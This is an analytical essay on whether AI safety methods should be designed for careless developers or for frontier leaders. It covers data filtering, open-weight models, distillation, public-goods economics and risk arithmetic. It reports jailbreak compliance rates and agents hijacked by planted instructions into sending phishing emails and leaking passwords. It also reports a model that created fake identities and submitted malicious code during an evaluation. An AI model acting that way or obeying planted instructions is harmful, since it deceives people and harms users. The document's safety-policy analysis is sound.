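# Designing AI safety techniques for the least careful developer

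## What does it mean to design for the least careful developer?

AI safety techniques are methods for getting an AI model to behave as its developer intends and for limiting the harm it can do. Most come from skilled research teams that want the techniques to work and test them on models they know well. A careless developer is anyone who will apply a safety technique hastily, partially or not at all, though not necessarily out of malice. Designing for the least careful developer means judging a technique by how much good it does when such a developer is responsible for applying it.

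A language model gets most of its knowledge from an enormous collection of text, so a developer who does not want it to help with biological weapons can filter the data, removing the relevant documents before training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that O'Brien and others built in 2025. It needed less than 1% of the computing power that went into training the model and greatly reduced what the model knew about dangerous biology. Suppose a three-person company copies the published filter to train a small model for biology students. The filter throws out many harmless documents, as O'Brien's did, and the company needs biology text, so someone loosens the threshold. Nobody reads a sample of what got through or runs the final evaluation that would show what the model still knows. The company can truthfully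 announce that it filtered its training data, but its model may be no safer than an unfiltered one.

That company is invented, but filtering does give uneven results. Casper and colleagues point to a test of OpenAI's gpt-oss model in which filtering was ineffective, and they suspect that the method is sensitive to the details of how a team carries it out. They cannot say which details, because developers often don't document how much data they removed. OpenAI is much larger than the three-person company in the example, so the details that matter are probably not obvious.

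Large companies skip evaluations too. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. In an apology reprinted by Android Authority, the team said it had not released a model for months and did not know the new release process. By then, several people had downloaded the model and reposted it on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models.

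### How a model is made, and where the safety steps drop out

Development begins with workers collecting, cleaning and filtering text, images and other data. In pretraining, the developer runs this data through a neural network and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, until it has learned broad patterns of language and fact. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Filtering is the main safety step at this stage. The developer may discover that a filter was faulty only after the run is over, and may then have to train the model again from scratch. A small team that cannot afford a second run therefore has a strong reason not to check the filter for faults.

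Pretraining produces a base model, which encodes a lot of information but has no consistent way of behaving. The developer then trains it on examples of good answers and uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to reward the responses people prefer. Safety training is the part of this stage meant to make the model decline harmful requests and otherwise behave as intended. Careful developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. A careless developer can stop after the first round, or test only whether the model is useful.

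The developer then builds the model into a product, often with a separate filter that blocks harmful questions and answers, and releases it. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers, where they can watch for misuse, repair faults and withdraw a bad version. Others publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Anyone with the weights can easily switch off the filter, and the publisher cannot monitor or recall the copies.

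Many models are modified after their weights are published. Other people fine-tune them, which means training them further on a smaller dataset to suit a particular task, and someone else may then alter the resulting derivative. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses the term "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another party's model in this way, from individuals to large corporations. A hospital programmer who fine-tunes a model on clinical notes did not choose the original filter or see the original tests, and may not know that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training. Repeating the safety tests after fine-tuning is a separate step, and probably the easiest one to skip, because the original model was already known as safe.

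### Hurry, lack of means and lack of concern

Developers skip these steps for different reasons, and what helps with one reason may do nothing for another.

Some developers would run the method if they had time. The clearest case is a rushed frontier leader, a company whose models are among the most capable in the world. It may have excellent safety staff but also a rival some months behind it. Such a company would benefit from a quicker method, with fewer steps and no new infrastructure, or one that is on by default. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* calls this company a "rushed reasonable developer", which will choose whatever adds the most safety for the resources it takes.

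Small labs and most people who fine-tune open-weight models, by contrast, would run the method but can't. They may have no specialist who can judge whether an answer about pathogens is dangerous, no budget for a second training run, and no record of how the original developer trained the model. Williams and colleagues note that downstream developers may be unable to find the risks they have created, let alone reduce them, because they lack access to the underlying model or information about it. Making a method twice as fast does little for someone without the test data. Someone better equipped has to supply what is missing, either by providing free datasets and tests or by building safeguards into the weights before release. Williams and colleagues also point out that the original developer cannot foresee every modification others will make, which limits what built-in safeguards can do.

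Other developers could run the method but will not, including some fast followers and some hobbyists who fine-tune models for fun. A fast follower reaches the leaders' capabilities some months later, often by copying their methods or their outputs. Copying can take little data. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples produced by stronger models. Copying does not oblige the follower to repeat the leader's safety work. Making a safety method cheaper or easier to use will not persuade a developer who places no value on the result. Such a developer will adopt the method if it also improves the product, or if customers, staff or a government insist. Redwood Research warns that a company under this kind of pressure will aim to satisfy whoever is applying it, which may have little to do with how safe the model is.

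Real developers do not fit neatly into categories. A company that says it had no time may have spent its time on other things, and outsiders can rarely check. The WizardLM 2 team had Microsoft's resources and cared enough to pull the model within hours, but it had forgotten to run the toxicity test before release. A release tool that blocked uploads of untested models would have helped, but a cheaper test would not have.

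None of these developers is trying to make a model dangerous, but some people are. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and they report that altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Designing against saboteurs is much harder, because a safeguard has to survive deliberate attempts to remove it, not just neglect. With enough fine-tuning, anyone can undo any safeguard now known. The best defences last several hundred steps of further training when outside testers attack them, which may take minutes. A technique that fails completely against a saboteur can still do a lot of good among people who never think to remove it. The two problems overlap when a careless developer downloads a derivative model whose safeguards a saboteur has already removed.

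### From a published method to reduced risk

A published method reduces risk only if developers hear of it, adopt it, run it correctly and keep it on. Treat each condition as a fraction of the developers who met the one before. The product of the four is the share of developers whom the method actually protects, and multiplying that share by the method's effect where it works gives the harm prevented overall:

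harm prevented = effect × known × adopted × run correctly × kept on

The numbers below are invented. The strong method might be an elaborate filtering and testing programme, and the weak one a small set of safety examples that a popular training tool mixes in automatically.

| | Strong method | Weak method |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who know of it | 80% | 90% |
| Of those, share who adopt it | 10% | 80% |
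| Of those, share who run it correctly | 50% | 90% |
| Of those, share who keep it on | 50% | 80% |
| **Developers protected** | **2%** | **52%** |
| Harm it prevents where it works | 90% | 20% |
| **Harm prevented overall** | **1.8%** | **10.4%** |

The weak method prevents nearly six times as much harm. If the inventors of the strong method improved it until it prevented all harm wherever it runs, the total harm prevented would rise only from 1.8% to 2%. If they instead made it easier to use, and adoption rose from 10% to 20%, the total would double.

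Public health has used this arithmetic for more than two decades, in a framework called RE-AIM. NCCMT's *Assessing the public health impact of health promotion initiatives* sets out the method, in which an evaluator scores a programme from 0 to 1 on its reach, efficacy, adoption, implementation and maintenance, then multiplies the five scores. *Evaluating the impact of health promotion programs* (Glasgow, Klesges and colleagues, 2006) works through the example of an imaginary health department choosing between two ways to help smokers quit. An intensive group course with medication beats a telephone programme, 0.078 to 0.03, on reach and effect among the smokers who could take part. But the telephone programme scores higher, perhaps 0.22 to 0.04, on how many clinics and other organisations would adopt it and deliver it properly. Multiplying each programme's two scores makes the telephone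 programme about twice as good overall. The paper also cites a real case that resembles the three-person company, in which a hospital programme helped smokers quit for good when a trained counsellor ran it but not when respiratory therapists did.

Researchers seldom measure the later links. In *RE-AIM Planning and Evaluation Framework*, Glasgow, Harden and colleagues (2019) examined reviews of the health literature and found that studies reported adoption and maintenance far less often than the other dimensions. AI safety may well have the same gap. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to train a model so that its safeguards resist removal. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025 and found that none mentioned using any of these methods, though some developers may have used them without reporting it.

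The formula is rough, and its creators in public health acknowledge that nobody can prove multiplying the scores is better than adding or weighting them. When applied to AI, it also treats a partly implemented method as worthless, though a partly implemented filter might do some good. It also assumes that adopting a method changes nothing else. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes that assumption. It argues that without regulation, cautious labs adopt new safety methods and slow down while reckless labs ignore them and pull ahead, so the leading lab ends up more reckless than before. If that is right, the formula should include a negative term for this effect.

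The table's most important fault is that it counts every developer equally. Suppose instead that one leading frontier developer accounts for 70% of the danger and runs the strong method well. The method then prevents 63% of all harm, whatever other developers do, and it hardly matters how many of them use the weak method. Whether to design for careless developers depends largely on how the danger is spread among developers, and people who work on AI safety disagree about that.

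### The two positions

One side holds that a safety method should suit the least careful developer. Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI told alignment researchers at the end of 2025 that, for many risks, "we're only as safe as the least safe model" (Gleave, 2025, *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*). Gleave argued that this is especially true of misuse, because criminals will look for the model that is easiest to abuse. More companies in more countries now build models at or near the frontier, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones, so dangerous capabilities do not stay with careful companies for long. Gleave wants every model above a fixed level of danger to be protected, and wants methods so good that developers adopt them out of self-interest,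 as they did with RLHF. No law requires RLHF, but a company without it would have a worse product. Protecting every dangerous model is a more demanding standard than the table suggests. If criminals can move freely to the least protected model, a method that covers 52% of developers may prevent much less than half of the misuse it seems to.

The other side would design for whoever builds the most dangerous system first, because new dangers appear first in the most capable models. In the Bletchley Declaration, which Bengio and colleagues quote, the governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit said that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". If the first system able to cause a catastrophe does cause one, it will not matter how well later developers would have behaved. The leaders are also few and well funded, so a method that needs fifty specialists can work there, and careful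 companies with the strongest systems might use them to contain what careless ones build later. Some people on this side also expect the leaders' safety methods to spread. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, argues in Robert Wiblin's summary of their interview that a company can get very large safety benefits for a sacrifice in cost or performance so small that other companies will adopt the same measures.

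The two positions lead to the same recommendations if the leading developer is itself careless. Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* (2025) describes this as quite plausible where one company is clearly ahead. Where many companies deploy powerful AI at once, Shlegeris thinks it very likely that at least some will be just as careless.

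## How far do fast followers and small labs fall short on safety?

The case for designing safety methods around careless developers depends on how far those developers fall behind careful ones. The evidence on large companies comes from what they publish about their safety work and how their models behave in tests, but there is almost no such evidence on small labs.

### What companies disclose

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts graded the domains they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades into an overall grade for each company. Anthropic ranked first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

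| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Published a safety framework | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | No | No |
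| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No | No |

Only four of the 37 indicators are scores on safety benchmarks. Many of the others record what a company has disclosed or promised, such as its whistleblowing policy or its safety framework, a document setting out the dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. One indicator is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. The institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor practice from poor transparency and has to take official reports as true. So a company that tested its models thoroughly but published nothing would score badly.

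The followers look further behind on testing for risks than on how their models behave. For risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities, Z.ai and Alibaba each got an F and Google DeepMind got a C+. For current harms, the domain most closely related to model behavior, the two Chinese companies each got a C-, just below Google DeepMind and above Meta. That domain also counts lawsuits, safety incidents and military work, which lowered the grades of some companies with good benchmark scores, so the followers' models may be further behind than these grades suggest.

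Lack of resources explains little of this. Writing a safety framework costs little next to training a model, and Z.ai had a stock market value of about $65 billion in July 2026. It may have internal rules that it does not publish, since Chinese regulation puts less weight on voluntary public documents than American practice does. xAI has even less excuse. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, speculatively estimates that xAI used about a hundred times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as DeepSeek used for V3.2. Yet the index's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. They credited Z.ai and Alibaba with dedicated teams, though such a team can be too small or too weak to delay a release.

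The gap between followers and leaders can shrink because the leaders get worse. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to agreed danger thresholds. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The reason seems to be hurry, since these companies have the staff and have written the rules but don't want to stop while a rival carries on. None of the nine companies had tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, which measures how much AI helps people do something dangerous. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished their work only after some period of broad use inside the company.

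### How the models behave under test

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt meant to get round a model's safety training, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested the models as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords.

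The evaluation was also a political document. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to study Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to declare that "American AI dominates". The 94% figure comes from a single jailbreak technique, and another might have shown a smaller gap. Still, if the models were equally well protected, one technique would be very unlikely to produce a gap this large.

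The next summer's results were better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested an open-weight model that Z.ai had released in June. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, even when CAISI added a public jailbreak, and publicly available hijacking attacks never succeeded against it. It resisted automated attacks for longer than the other open-weight models in the test, but not for as long as the closed American ones. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American models.

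GLM-5.2 did worst on long practical tasks. CAISI gave it ten that involved developing working exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, and it refused none of them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a similar result from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management. GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking tasks or its biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark. Z.ai's safety training seems to cover questions that sound malicious much better than work that could do damage. A hurried team might well end up with the same gap, because lists of malicious questions are easy to find and long practical tasks need experts to write and grade them.

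CAISI's comparison puts open-weight models at a disadvantage because it ran the American models with their developers' separate filters and the Chinese models without any added filters, as they would run on a user's own computers. The comparison fairly tests what each model will do for a stranger, but it does not reliably show how carefully each company trained its model. Some of the gap comes from publishing the weights, and Z.ai would have faced that part however good its safety staff were. To measure that part, CAISI would have to test the American models without their filters, or GLM-5.2 with similar ones.

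Filters don't make closed models safe either. FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, as The Next Web also reports. Google is a frontier leader, with the third-highest score in the index.

In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards for this test to measure capability, so the results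 do not show how much more readily K3 helps with an attack than the American models available to the public.

There is some evidence that the Chinese companies have the skill to do better. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did, though this could simply reflect their training data. But according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek used Claude to write acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer away from censored topics. If Anthropic is right, DeepSeek can shape what its models will discuss when it has a reason to. Graham Webster of Stanford notes in The Next Web's account that China's AI rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse. Still, keeping a model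 off a topic is easier than making it resist a determined attacker, so lack of skill may explain some of the 94%.

Followers can become more careful as their models become more dangerous. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it initially gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights because of the hacking risk. Epoch AI was ranking GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model by mid-October, so the delay probably lasted about two months at most. Mistral, which came last in the index, has since released Shieldstral, a free filter other developers can use to screen text and images.

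### How many months behind

Fast followers are several months behind the leaders, though estimates vary with the test. Any neglect of safety on their part therefore matters more than it would if they were years behind.

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of about two months. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, whereas CAISI fixed its list in advance and included tests that no developer could have seen. CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 imply a lag of about six months overall and four in hacking.

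Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months from January to May 2026. It counted an open model as caught up when its score was not significantly worse than the closed model's. When it required a higher score, the lag was six months. Epoch AI's most recent estimate, given in *Open-weight models*, covers only hacking and put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October 2026. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a range of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released during most of 2025.

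Much of the disagreement probably comes from public benchmarks, whose questions a developer can train for. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Followers seem to put effort into the scores that customers see, since a company in a hurry has little reason to improve results that buyers don't ask for. Z.ai, for example, reported coding results for GLM-5.2 but none for safeguards or resistance to hijacking.

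There is no equivalent estimate of how many months followers trail on safety. CAISI used different tests for DeepSeek in 2025 and GLM-5.2 in 2026, so the two results don't show a trend. Being months behind probably isn't the only reason for the gap, because the American models in the 2026 safeguard and security tests included Claude Opus 4.6, which CAISI rates about equal to GLM-5.2 at hacking. The next section covers how much danger a follower can cause while several months behind.

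### Do safeguards travel when a follower copies a leader?

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic alleges that three Chinese companies distilled Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributes over 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic later accused Alibaba of an even larger campaign.

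Anthropic says that models built by training on Claude's answers are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. It gives no test results and has a commercial interest in stopping the copying, but the claim is plausible. The filters around Claude are separate software, so a copier does not get them. A copy could learn Claude's safety behavior only from its answers, and Anthropic says the copiers mostly asked for coding, reasoning and tool use. Good answers to programming questions contain few refusals to learn from.

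Some attitudes pass from one model to another through ordinary answers. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained two versions of the same model, one more willing than the other to accept harm to people in pursuit of its goals. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions, with no harmful requests or refusals among them, and Tang and Yen trained smaller models on each version's correct answers. They then gave the small models workplace decisions where the option that best served the goal put people at risk. One small model avoided the harm 59% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31% of the time after learning from the other. The effect was weaker and less consistent when the teachers came from a different model family.

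The small models' refusals of harmful requests showed no consistent pattern. This doesn't prove that refusals fail to transfer, because the two teachers refused at almost the same rate and their students had almost no difference to inherit. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) comes closer to testing whether refusals transfer. Its teachers refused almost every time a hidden trigger appeared in a request. Students trained only on the teachers' text picked up little of this behavior. Students that also learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next word could pick up much more, but a company copying a closed model usually sees only text. Refusing to help with a weapon also happens only in certain situations, so it may be lost in the same way. The loss could be smaller, though, because this behavior is much broader than a response to one hidden trigger.

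A follower could deliberately train on a leader's refusals, but even this works imperfectly. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) found that models that learned safety reasoning from a stronger model remained less safe than their teacher and could keep unsafe habits from before the training. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which copying a well-behaved teacher's outputs produced a less safe student model. These are all researchers' experiments, and there seems to be no public test of a follower's own product before and after the company trained it on a leader's outputs.

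A leader's filters might also protect people by keeping dangerous skills out of the data that followers copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as an explanation for K3's weak hacking scores. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, and Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about offensive hacking. The explanation fits, but so does the simpler one that followers do worse on tests they have not prepared for. Filters would also give only limited protection, because followers can train these skills without copying them. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws by letting it practise, and reported a higher score than Fable 5 on one hacking benchmark.

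Distillation probably makes carelessness more common, whether or not the original model's safeguards carry over to the copy. A leading lab that develops a model with a dangerous capability over many months has time to notice the capability and build tests for it, but a company that copies it in a few weeks can have a product ready before anyone there has learned what to test for.

### Small labs

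All these measurements leave out small labs, largely by design. The Future of Life Institute chose companies mainly from a leaderboard of the most capable models, and CAISI and UK AISI concentrate on models that might be close to the frontier. Even among large companies, the least information about safety staffing is available for those with the lowest scores. Four of the five lowest-scoring companies did not answer the institute's survey, which asks about safety teams.

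Small labs probably test less than Z.ai or Mistral do, given the shortages of staff and test data described earlier. Their models may not behave worse, however, because many small labs start from a larger company's open-weight model and inherit some of its safety training, although their own fine-tuning can then weaken it. It is also hard to tell from published results why a lab skipped a test, since a lab with no biologist and a lab with no interest in biology would both publish nothing on the subject. A survey would have to ask small labs who works on safety, which tests they ran before their last release and why they left out the others. No such survey appears to be public.

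## Does the danger come from the least careful developer or from the leader?

Fast followers test their models less than the leaders do and reach the same capabilities several months later. Whether the followers or the leaders put the public in more danger depends on how developers' safety efforts combine. Economists have studied the same problem in flood defences, city walls and vaccination, where many people contribute to a shared protection and some try harder than others.

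### Sum, weakest link and best shot

Protection from an AI catastrophe would be a public good, because everyone would benefit whether or not they helped provide it, and one person's benefit would leave no less for anyone else. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that the amount of a public good society gets may be the sum of individual contributions, the smallest contribution (the weakest link) or the largest (the best shot).

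Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, illustrate this with a medieval city. If each family guards its own stretch of wall during a siege, the city is only as safe as the laziest family makes it. If two champions settle the dispute by single combat, the outcome depends on the best knight. In a war of attrition, everyone's effort counts. In software, one careless programmer can introduce a vulnerability, while the work of many testers adds up. They conclude that software companies should hire more testers, and fewer but more competent programmers.

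Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, works out how much effort each party would choose. A party gains v if the system works and pays c for each unit of effort x, so its expected payoff is

P(F) × v − c × x

where P is the probability that the system works and F is the sum, minimum or maximum of everyone's effort. To put numbers on this, suppose the chance of failure is e^(−F), so that each extra unit of effort removes about 63% of the remaining risk. A developer working alone would stop when the chance of failure had fallen to c/v. A careful developer that values success at 20 times the cost of a unit of effort would stop at 5%, and a careless one that values it at 10 times would stop at 10%. If efforts add up, or if only the best one counts, the careful developer does all the work and the risk is 5%. If the weakest link decides, the risk is 10%, because the careful developer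 gains nothing by doing more than the careless one.

In the weakest-link case, making safety cheaper for the careful developer does not change the risk, while halving its cost for the careless developer lowers the risk to 5%. This is the economic argument for designing methods that careless developers can use. It applies to developers who are rushed or short of resources, since both raise the cost of effort, but not to those who place no value on safety. Varian also shows that when costs differ between parties, adding more parties makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because the least able member of a large group is likely to be worse than the least able member of a small one.

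People seem to respond to these structures. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule, as theory predicts. A follower that expects the leader's discoveries to protect everyone therefore has a reason to leave safety to the leader. But the players in these experiments moved one after another, whereas AI developers often can't see how much their rivals are doing.

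Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply the three structures to safety work in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. Shared testing standards need contributions from many developers and governments, partly because companies could otherwise move to places with looser rules. Basic monitoring is a weakest-link task, like disease surveillance, because an outbreak can start wherever nobody is looking. Research breakthroughs are best shots, because one team can find a technique that everyone else then uses. However, a technique does little for the weakest link if only a skilled team can apply it.

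Harms can be sorted in a similar way. A biological attack is a weakest-link problem if the attacker needs only one model that will help. Everyday harms from AI products, such as bad advice or biased decisions, add up across developers. Loss of control, in which people can't stop an AI system from acting against their wishes, is harder to classify. It is a weakest-link problem if any runaway system could overwhelm everyone, but closer to a best-shot problem if the best-protected developer's systems could stop such a system.

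### When one careless developer is enough

Karnofsky has compared the development of very powerful AI to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could endanger every racer. Some racers are cautious, while others don't take seriously the risk that AI systems could form dangerous aims of their own. A cautious company may cause a disaster itself if it moves too fast, but if it moves too slowly, an incautious company may get ahead and cause one instead. Karnofsky would find this nerve-wracking even if safety added only 10% to the work of building a powerful system, because many companies might be building one and some would not do the extra work.

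A developer could cause a disaster without being reckless. AI Safety Fundamentals, which runs courses on AI safety, points out that a single well-intentioned developer could misjudge its system and deploy it. Suppose ten developers each build a dangerous system, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that its system is safe. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 65%.

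Competition makes mistakes more likely. A company that cuts corners keeps the profits from arriving early and bears only a small part of the risk it creates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, notes that a developer who slows down for safety directly loses ground to competitors, while the benefits go to society at large.

AI Safety Fundamentals expects the danger to be greatest after someone can build powerful AI but before anyone can build it safely. Many developers may acquire the dangerous capability during that period. The danger should fall once affordable protective methods exist. A small lab may not be able to afford them until long after a frontier leader has solved the problem for itself, unless somebody makes the solution cheap.

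### Why the leader may matter more

A follower's carelessness can cause a catastrophe only if its model is capable enough. After DeepSeek matched OpenAI's reasoning model o1, Lawfare observed that this posed little specific risk, although DeepSeek's model had fewer protections. DeepSeek had copied general reasoning skills, and copying the ability to help with biological weapons would be riskier. That ability first appeared in a leader's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

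The leader may also cause harm before it releases anything. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn in *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026) that some of the most serious future risks might come from AI that companies use internally. Followers would not be involved in such an accident, and safeguards on public products would not prevent it. Blomquist and colleagues worry that treating safety as a shared global task could weaken the responsibility of the leading developers and governments, which have most of the power to act.

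Karnofsky now puts much weight on the power of the leading companies. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, he imagines that the three most successful companies take some safety measures, a second group takes fewer and a third takes none. In this scenario, the first group's AI systems run most of the economy, and they detect and sabotage dangerous systems elsewhere. Asked in effect who would win if the good side had 99%, 90% or even 70% of the resources, he answers, "Probably the side with more resources." He compares this to policing, where criminals ignore rules that bind the police, yet most countries keep reasonable order.

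Karnofsky acknowledges that this depends on the careless companies staying behind. Wiblin, the interviewer, suggests several ways it could fail. The company with the best model might also be the most reckless, and extremely fast progress could make its systems impossible for anyone to stop. A country afraid of falling behind might give military power to an AI product from a company with poor safety practices. Terrorists could look for the model most willing to help with a biological weapon. Karnofsky grants that recklessness is an advantage in some of these cases and that biological weapons may be an exception, but he still thinks a good outcome is more likely than not if the safe side has most of the resources.

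The policing comparison is reassuring only if no single crime can destroy the country. It also depends on the leading companies having most of the deployed power, which nobody seems to have measured. Sales would be a poor measure, since a company can have many customers even if its systems can't stop an attack.

Counting the leaders' systems as resources on the safe side raises a further problem. Anthropic came first in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, but its Mythos 5 model created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub during an evaluation in July 2026, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026). Anthropic called the behavior severe. One incident doesn't show that Mythos 5 would be useless for defence. But the leaders can only use their systems to guard against everyone else's if they can trust them, so the incident is a reason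 to keep working on the leaders' safety.

### A worked comparison

Imagine one leader and three followers. The leader has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, each follower has a 10% chance, and the risks are independent, so that one developer's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

total risk = 1 − (1 − leader's risk) × (1 − follower's risk)³

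which comes to 30.7%. One research team offers a demanding method that halves the leader's risk but is too difficult for the followers. Another offers a simple method that cuts everyone's risk by a fifth.

| | Followers at 10% each | Followers at 2% each |
|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 30.7% | 10.6% |
| Leader's risk halved | 28.9% | 8.2% |
| Everyone's risk cut by a fifth | 25.2% | 8.5% |

The simple method prevents about three times as much risk as the demanding one when the followers' risk is 10%, but the demanding method is slightly better when their risk is 2%. The leader's risk and the effectiveness of each method are the same in both cases.

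Which method is better depends on the leader's share of the danger. In the first case, the four separate risks add up to 35 percentage points, and the leader accounts for 5 of them, or 14%. In the second case, the leader accounts for 5 of 11, or 45%. When the risks are small, the demanding method is better if the leader's share is larger than the simple method's reduction in risk divided by the demanding method's reduction. Here that is 20% divided by 50%, or 40%. With three identical followers, the two methods are equally good when each follower's risk is about 2.5%.

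The number of followers matters as much as how careless each one is. With ten followers at 2% each, the total risk would start at 22.4%. Halving the leader's risk would lower it to 20.3%, and the simple method would lower it to 18.3%. The leader would then be more dangerous than any one follower but much less dangerous than all ten together.

The simple method also depends on the followers adopting it. If the leader and one follower in the original example adopt it and the other two ignore it, the total risk is 28.5%, only slightly below the 28.9% from working on the leader alone. If no follower adopts it, the total is 30.0%. The example also leaves out the resources needed to develop each method, which affect how researchers should divide their effort.

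### When developers fail together

Developers use similar data and training methods and copy one another's models, so their risks are probably not independent. In the extreme case, whenever a safer developer's system fails, every riskier developer's system fails too, so the total risk equals the most dangerous developer's risk. In the original example, this is 10%. Halving the leader's risk leaves the total at 10%, while the simple method reduces it to 8%. If each follower's risk is 2% instead, the total is the leader's 5%. Halving the leader's risk then reduces the total to 2.5%, while the simple method reduces it to 4%.

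If developers' risks overlap completely, the total risk is smaller than if they were independent, but only work on the riskiest developer reduces it. This is the weakest-link rule in its pure form. If the risks are independent, every developer adds to the total, so improving any one of them helps a little. The real situation is probably somewhere between the two, and nobody has good data on where.

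Copying could strengthen the case for working on the leader. If followers build on the leader's model, improving that model may improve theirs too. If halving the leader's risk also lowered each follower's from 10% to 8.5%, the total would fall to 25.3%, about as low as with the simple method. This works only for improvements that carry over when the model is copied, which may not include refusals and does not include the leader's separate filters.

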